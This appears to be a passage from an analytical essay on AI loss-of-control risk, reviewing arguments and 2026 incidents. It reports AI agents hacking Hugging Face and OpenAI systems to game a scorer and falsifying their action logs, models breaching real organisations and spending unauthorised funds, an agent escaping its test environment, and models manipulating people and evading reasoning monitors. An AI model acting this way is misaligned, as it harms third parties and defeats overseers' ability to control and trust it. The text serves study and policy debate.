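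The comparison with plants is also less reassuring than Richards and colleagues intended. People have good reason to preserve plants, but plants don't control what people do. Similarly, a superintelligence that needed human workers would have a reason to keep them alive and working even if humanity had lost control.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* discusses a related claim, that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as recklessness or believing the hype. If every careless decision to trust a machine counts as a human failing, the claim is true of almost any technology and gives little guidance. Even to address those failings, people would need to study AI takeover, because they can't tell which decisions are careless without knowing what the machine could do with the access they give it.

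### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, not as a separate species that might become superintelligent. They don't think keeping it under control requires drastic policies. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but are still "normal" in their sense.

Part of their case is that inventions take time to change anything. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates several stages. Language models are an invention, and a code editor that uses one is a product. Some people then start making simple apps with the product, and they change how they work to take full advantage of it only later. He stresses the big gap between models and products, and says that testing a model doesn't show whether products based on it will be useful.

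The gap between test results and real-world performance could also hold back an AI that was trying to escape human control. A model might do very well in hacking tests but fail in a real company's network, where much of the equipment is undocumented and the server it is looking for may be disconnected. Slow adoption of AI would also give people time to find a model's weaknesses and to fix weaknesses in their own systems.

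In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a Substack reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, oliviahelens accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it a normal technology. The reply also calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. oliviahelens thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor may still have the right policies, but for nearly the opposite reason: because AI is not normal, Western countries shouldn't slow down their defences.

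The objection about gradual effects is good. Companies are slow to adopt new technology because they have to retrain staff and redesign their work. An AI that broke into a network wouldn't have to wait for this. Slow adoption is better protection against a gradual loss of control, since people can't come to depend on systems they haven't started using.

As people adopt AI, they also give it more access. Stix and colleagues think adoption will probably lead to a *state of vulnerability*, in which AI systems have, or could get, enough ability and access to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. A country could take twenty years to reach this state, with every stage looking like normal technological progress. The country's safety would depend on the limits people had placed on the systems along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation that people stay in control is not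 evidence that they will.

### If AGI is an illusion

Many critics share the complaint in the title of a 2025 article, *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance*. If AGI is an illusion, governments that prepare for it may neglect the harm existing AI does.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds little evidence of such neglect. In 2024 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Public interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown while concern about extinction has increased. The two concerns may still compete for money or attention, but this doesn't seem to have done much damage so far.

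Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones, which might be just as disruptive. Transformer complains that arguments about AGI make the risks of AI easy to dismiss, because nobody agrees on what AGI is and it can seem very far off. Someone who thinks the term is meaningless can still ask what a particular AI agent could do with access to a power company's network, and whether the company's engineers could remove it.

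## What AI agents have done outside human control (from 2025)

Until 2025, arguments about loss of control relied mostly on thought experiments and small laboratory tests. In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' computers although nobody had told them to. These incidents are evidence about what kind of system acts outside its instructions and how long people take to notice. They can't show whether a more capable system could stay out of control, because people stopped the agents or the agents' runs ended.

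Earlier, in December 2025, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME agent noticed it trying to mine cryptocurrency and open an unauthorised connection to an outside server, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has published a catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, that lists 24 cases from public documents and two that companies shared anonymously. Of the 24, 21 come from Anthropic's own safety reports, probably more because Anthropic publishes a lot than because its models behave badly.

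### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a test program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. OpenAI used the main model involved only for internal research and ran it with fewer safeguards than its products.

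No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck on them began leaving messages for one another in a shared software service. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

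Wijk and colleagues traced the attack to a mistaken belief about the test. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the paper describing the test and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained each flag and disqualify them for cheating. Hundreds of agents therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

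Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were after the test's solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues describe a different motive, though in both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test. Wijk and colleagues' account is probably the better one, because they could read the agents' recorded reasoning.

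That is a modest goal, and it led some of them to behave much as Omohundro had predicted of his chess robot. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and passwords that might be useful to the group. Training may also explain this behavior, even if no agent worked out for itself that access is useful. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this. Yoshua Bengio suggested something similar in a September essay, quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), writing that when a scoring program misses the cheating, it "pays out anyway". We can't tell from the incident which explanation is right, and both may be.

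The agents also tried to hide what they had done. They researched ways to edit the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some successful falsification, all small in scale. The agents were trying to deceive a scorer, whereas the AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn deceives people, but the falsified records would have misled a person too.

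#### What they reached and how it ended

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, copied some private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to this test or a similar one. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI.

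The attack on Hugging Face wound down before OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. A week later, a security alert led OpenAI to discover the agents' activity on its own systems. It began stopping the remaining runs, linked the agents to the attack the next day, and quarantined the main model. OpenAI does not mention any agent resisting these measures.

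So OpenAI had a working off switch throughout but, like Wiener's operator, didn't know it was time to use it. The first message between agents dates from 12 May. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. They repaired the service, accidentally wiping an earlier message board, and restarted the tests. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), he also alleges that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the company took it for a normal part of the test. No court has yet ruled on the complaint.

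Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI for their independent investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they said they had disclosed every removal that was important to their conclusions. Because they had about 1,300 very long transcripts, they had AI agents do much of the reading, though they described these agents as often unreliable. They also didn't examine the later break-in at OpenAI itself.

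### Anthropic's tests and OpenAI's later disclosures

Anthropic disclosed breaches of three real organisations in July and a fourth incident in September. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which the models had internet access by mistake. Hindustan Times summarises them:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional company as its target but reached a real business with a similar name, where it downloaded user data and deleted records.
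- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which real systems installed. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) put the number at 15.
- An internal research model compromised accounts that had nothing to do with its test, then backed off.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, failed, and went on to read a user's personal information on someone else's system.

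The first of these looks more like an error than a conflict with the testers, because the model carried out the attack they had asked for but on the wrong company. The last two models seem to have recognised that something was wrong, although only one withdrew.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in August that models from both companies would manipulate people to achieve a goal. It recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI with uneven abilities could manipulate people into helping with tasks it does badly.

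OpenAI set up a public page for incidents after July. By mid-October it listed 19, according to Forlini, and OpenAI had found most of them months after they happened. In one, an agent doing a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. In another, an agent paid for something it needed with cryptocurrency from a wallet the testers hadn't given it. Both agents questioned in their recorded reasoning whether this was allowed, and the second decided the money was "effectively abandoned".

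The incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November did no damage but is harder to explain. During training on 17 October, an agent had to write a document about health and fitness priorities. When a task produces more text than a model can work with at once, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. Cornelißen (2026), in *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie*, reports that the summary was accurate, but that the agent then started looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. It assumed that a colleague had changed its workspace, and eventually wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised address. OpenAI's automatic monitoring found the case, and the scripts never ran. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour was a side effect of training models to ignore malicious instructions hidden in text, but isn't sure.

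Monitoring worked less well on 20 September, when an agent escaped its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. California's complaint states that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that nobody intervened for another two hours. The company could have stopped its agents in July had it known what they were doing, but in September it knew and nothing stopped the run automatically. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most advanced models five days after the escape, and the complaint alleges that the pause lasted only five days.

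OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more routine case, in which the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after it took unwanted actions. OpenAI added tests and monitoring based on what had gone wrong, then restored limited access.

#### How many incidents there have been

The complaint also claims that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing but had made only 27 cases public. These were not necessarily all successful attacks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted about 340 reported incidents across the industry in the 30 days to 7 August. That is 11.3 a day, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. Such counts rise when more people use agents or report problems, even if each agent is no more likely to misbehave.

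Many of the reports concern ordinary products. NewCore, a security company, found that two agents from Elon Musk's xAI tried 31 times in five days to get into apps on its employees' accounts, and failed each time. According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, one owner told the agent four times not to act on its own.

### How serious the incidents were

On Stix and colleagues' scale, all of these incidents are deviations, the mildest of three degrees. Even the attack on Hugging Face is probably a deviation. According to the complaint, repairs occupied the company's security team for two weeks, a serious burden on one firm but far below the $1.4 billion at which bounded loss of control begins. The unsent email copies barely count as deviations, and no incident has come close to strict loss of control.

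The *International AI Safety Report*'s definition doesn't cover these events either, since people had a clear path to regaining control once they looked for it. The EU's wording probably does, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents in July. The description in a United Nations scientific panel's first report, from September, probably covers them too. Hindustan Times paraphrases it as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People who call these events "loss of control" are using one of these weaker senses.

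However, neither the damage from the July attack nor the scale's measure of persistence reflects how long the agents operated before anyone tried to stop them. They were easy to interrupt, but by then they had been exchanging messages on and off for nearly ten weeks, which shows that a system can keep operating without being good at avoiding capture if nobody is trying to stop it.

### How general the systems were

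The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on a single kind of problem, but they were not narrow systems. They read a research paper, inferred how someone might grade them, and negotiated with other agents. One agent assigned hundreds of jobs, about a tenth of all those assigned on the board while it was active, and others delegated parts of their own jobs. Some ran experiments that might ruin their own scores because the results would help the group.

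Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents, organised this way, reached milestones together that none could have reached alone. This gives some support to Karnofsky's argument that many copies can be powerful even if no single copy is. It also supports the view that one outstanding ability and moderate competence at many other things might be enough to escape confinement, since a program that could only find software flaws would not have benefited from a message board.

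The agents also made mistakes that a competent person probably wouldn't. They spent days working around a check that didn't exist, and large numbers of them believed it was real, as one would expect of copies. They ignored each other's requests to pause and got in each other's way. One agent had decided that running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems would be wrong, but when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as permission.

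Others refused. Some left the board when they found out what was happening there, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. It seems that an AI can't fully count on its copies to help with a takeover, just as a corporation couldn't count on its employees, at least when training has given the copies some objections.

#### Scores on broader tests

The best AI results of 2026 are far beyond what most people can do. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, mentions a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude in a form that a computer can check. The proof has not yet been accepted. Yudkowsky thought an AI might solve this problem before the world ended. The article also reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, "critical" for cybersecurity, its highest risk level, and "high", the next level down, for biology and chemistry. It is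 also the first model OpenAI has released that it rates "high" for the ability to improve AI.

Models also do well on long tasks and in unfamiliar environments, but these results are harder to interpret. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR 2026) puts this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which is about the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. A 50% success rate is also low for a plan with many necessary steps. A plan made up of five independent tasks of that length would succeed about 3% of the time.

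ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of small interactive environments that it has never seen, all of which people can solve. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing what stays in the model's context. How well the model learns unfamiliar tasks therefore depends on the software it runs with, so it's unclear which score describes the model.

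Managing what a model keeps in view is a substitute for memory, which has been a persistent weakness. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored models on ten equally weighted abilities taken from research on human intelligence, with 100% matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the total is out of date, but the weakness in memory may help explain two of the incidents. OpenAI found that agents often began communicating when one of them left a note as external memory and others came across it. The agent with the fitness document went astray just after a summary had replaced its record of the task, so weak memory may have caused the trouble.

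Whether any of these models is an AGI depends mostly on the definition. The Spanish newspaper Expansión covered GPT-6 Astra's release in September under the headline "AGI has arrived", but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed this, and the ARC Prize Foundation said it wasn't claiming the model was AGI. These models are clearly general in the weaker senses, since they do many kinds of work and can learn some tasks that nobody prepared them for. They probably don't meet the stronger standard of matching people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The models behind the July attack were older than GPT-6 Astra, so acting outside human control evidently didn't require meeting that standard.

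### What the experiments up to 2025 show

Incidents are hard to learn from because nobody controls the conditions. Researchers do control them in experiments, but so tightly that the results may not apply elsewhere. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined how strong the evidence is in 19 recent studies. They use one of the weaker definitions of loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. They considered only systems that seek power and left out passive loss of control.

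They identified eight properties that could contribute to such a loss and judged each study on three kinds of validity:

- *Construct validity* is whether the test measures the property it claims to measure. A model that correctly describes itself as a language model may only be repeating what it memorised.
- *Content validity* is whether it covers the whole property. A test of persuasion that used only political messages would miss a talent for fraud.
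- *External validity* is whether the result would hold in real use.

Three of the researchers independently rated each study as "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient" on each kind of validity, and the majority rating was used. Any "insufficient" rating made a study speculative. Otherwise, a study with mostly "caution" ratings counted as weak evidence for or against the property, and one with mostly "reasonable" ratings counted as strong evidence. Suppose a study finds that a model lies to its operators in an invented company. If the study is rated "reasonable" for construct validity and "caution" for the other two kinds, it makes deception weakly plausible. If it is rated "insufficient" for external validity because the company is too unrealistic, the finding is only speculative.

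| Property | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Broadest evidence, but the models may have been following patterns in artificial prompts |
| Reward hacking (cheating to get a reward) | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, but the behaviour was rare |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | Two studies for it, but the best-designed study is against it |
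| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies that disagree |
| Agency, including generality | Weakly plausible | Few or narrow experiments |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal) | Weakly plausible | Few or narrow experiments |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible | Few or narrow experiments |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Few or narrow experiments |

The overall verdict is also "weakly plausible". It describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of harm, so the risk could still be high or low. Uuk and colleagues mostly found flawed evidence for these properties, rather than good evidence against them. The verdict was no stronger even though they had chosen studies partly for their influence, which they warned favours striking results.

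The rating for situational awareness is the least secure. It would become "highly implausible" if the researchers scored the studies more strictly, and might become "weakly plausible" if they were more generous. It also seems the most clearly out of date. The assessment covers models released up to mid-2025, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of knowing when it is being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. The agents of July 2026 reasoned at length about who was scoring them and how, even if they got it wrong.

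No study in the assessment had high external validity, and Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible researchers could achieve it for the most dangerous properties. Researchers can't responsibly release an agent onto the internet to find out whether it will spread. The July attack happened on real systems, so it provides some of the real-world evidence that the experiments lacked, at least for reward hacking. It provides much less evidence about replication or self-preservation. OpenAI's account describes no agent copying its model to an outside computer, and the agents' runs ended without any reported attempt to keep them going.

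Generality appears in the assessment only as one part of agency, alongside autonomy and the complexity of a system's goals. Uuk and colleagues did not model how the properties combine, a limitation they acknowledge. Even good evidence for all eight properties would not show whether a system that had them could resist people for a month.

### What experts concluded in 2026

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, published months before the July attack, judged that no system it had examined could cause loss of control as it defined the term. Nothing in the incidents clearly contradicts that judgement. But they make the report's distinction between current misbehaviour and real loss of control look less clear-cut, because some of the abilities it lists, such as acting as an agent and evading oversight, appeared together in systems that OpenAI was only testing.

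Stuart Russell was more alarmed. In November he told a conference in India that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, since the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. He thought similar events could easily happen in financial markets. Russell was using "loss of control" in a weak sense, but his market example helps show how severe such events could be. The same agents could do much more damage in a market, though the flash crash suggests that much of it might be reversible.

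Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the most specific warning. In a September essay quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, he wrote that in 6–12 months a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The warning applies only if the swarm is more capable than July's and just as misaligned, and he gave no probability. On Stix and colleagues' scale, this would be a bounded loss of control if people could eventually clear the infected machines. The agents would have to be much better at hacking and resourceful enough to survive clean-up efforts, but nothing in the scenario requires them to match people at everything.

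Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, personally thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. He also says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, so he seems to be concerned mainly with systems far more general than today's. Amodei's warning is about a different danger, so someone could accept it and still reject Hubinger's.

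In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators of the July attack called it a major warning shot and said it might be the last. OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot". The agents left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read, and a warning shot is useful only if the next system fails in a similarly visible way.

#### Ordinary security failures

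Other people see these incidents as failures of security and management. The security expert Bruce Schneier said that a company whose agent causes harm is like the owner of a dog that bites someone, who can't avoid blame by saying that the dog went rogue. California's complaint similarly accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and creating a public nuisance.

OpenAI's own findings support much of this. It had not applied the safeguards on its public products to the July tests. It later found that using ChatGPT's standard software and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. If its current monitoring had been running, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

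Even with a hundredfold reduction, the number of break-outs depends on how many agents are running. If one agent in 100 would break out without these safeguards, 20,000 agents would produce about 200 break-outs without them and about two with them. In July the agents shared their discoveries, so a single break-out could have helped many others. Security measures therefore have to prevent agents from communicating as well as from escaping.

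The security explanation also better explains some events that had nothing to do with agents. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and US air traffic systems in November, the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated a contact's suggestion that a superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that the causes were a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

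But the July attack can be both a security failure and a loss of control. Even when security is poor, it matters whether anyone is trying to exploit it. Here the attackers were AI agents that the company itself was testing, and no person had directed them to attack anyone. Schneier's dog comparison is about who should pay for the damage, and it would apply equally if nobody could catch the dog.

The main disagreement about the future is whether security will improve as fast as the agents. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' recorded reasoning, and thezvi notes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. For now, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can catch individual attempts at sabotage or escape.
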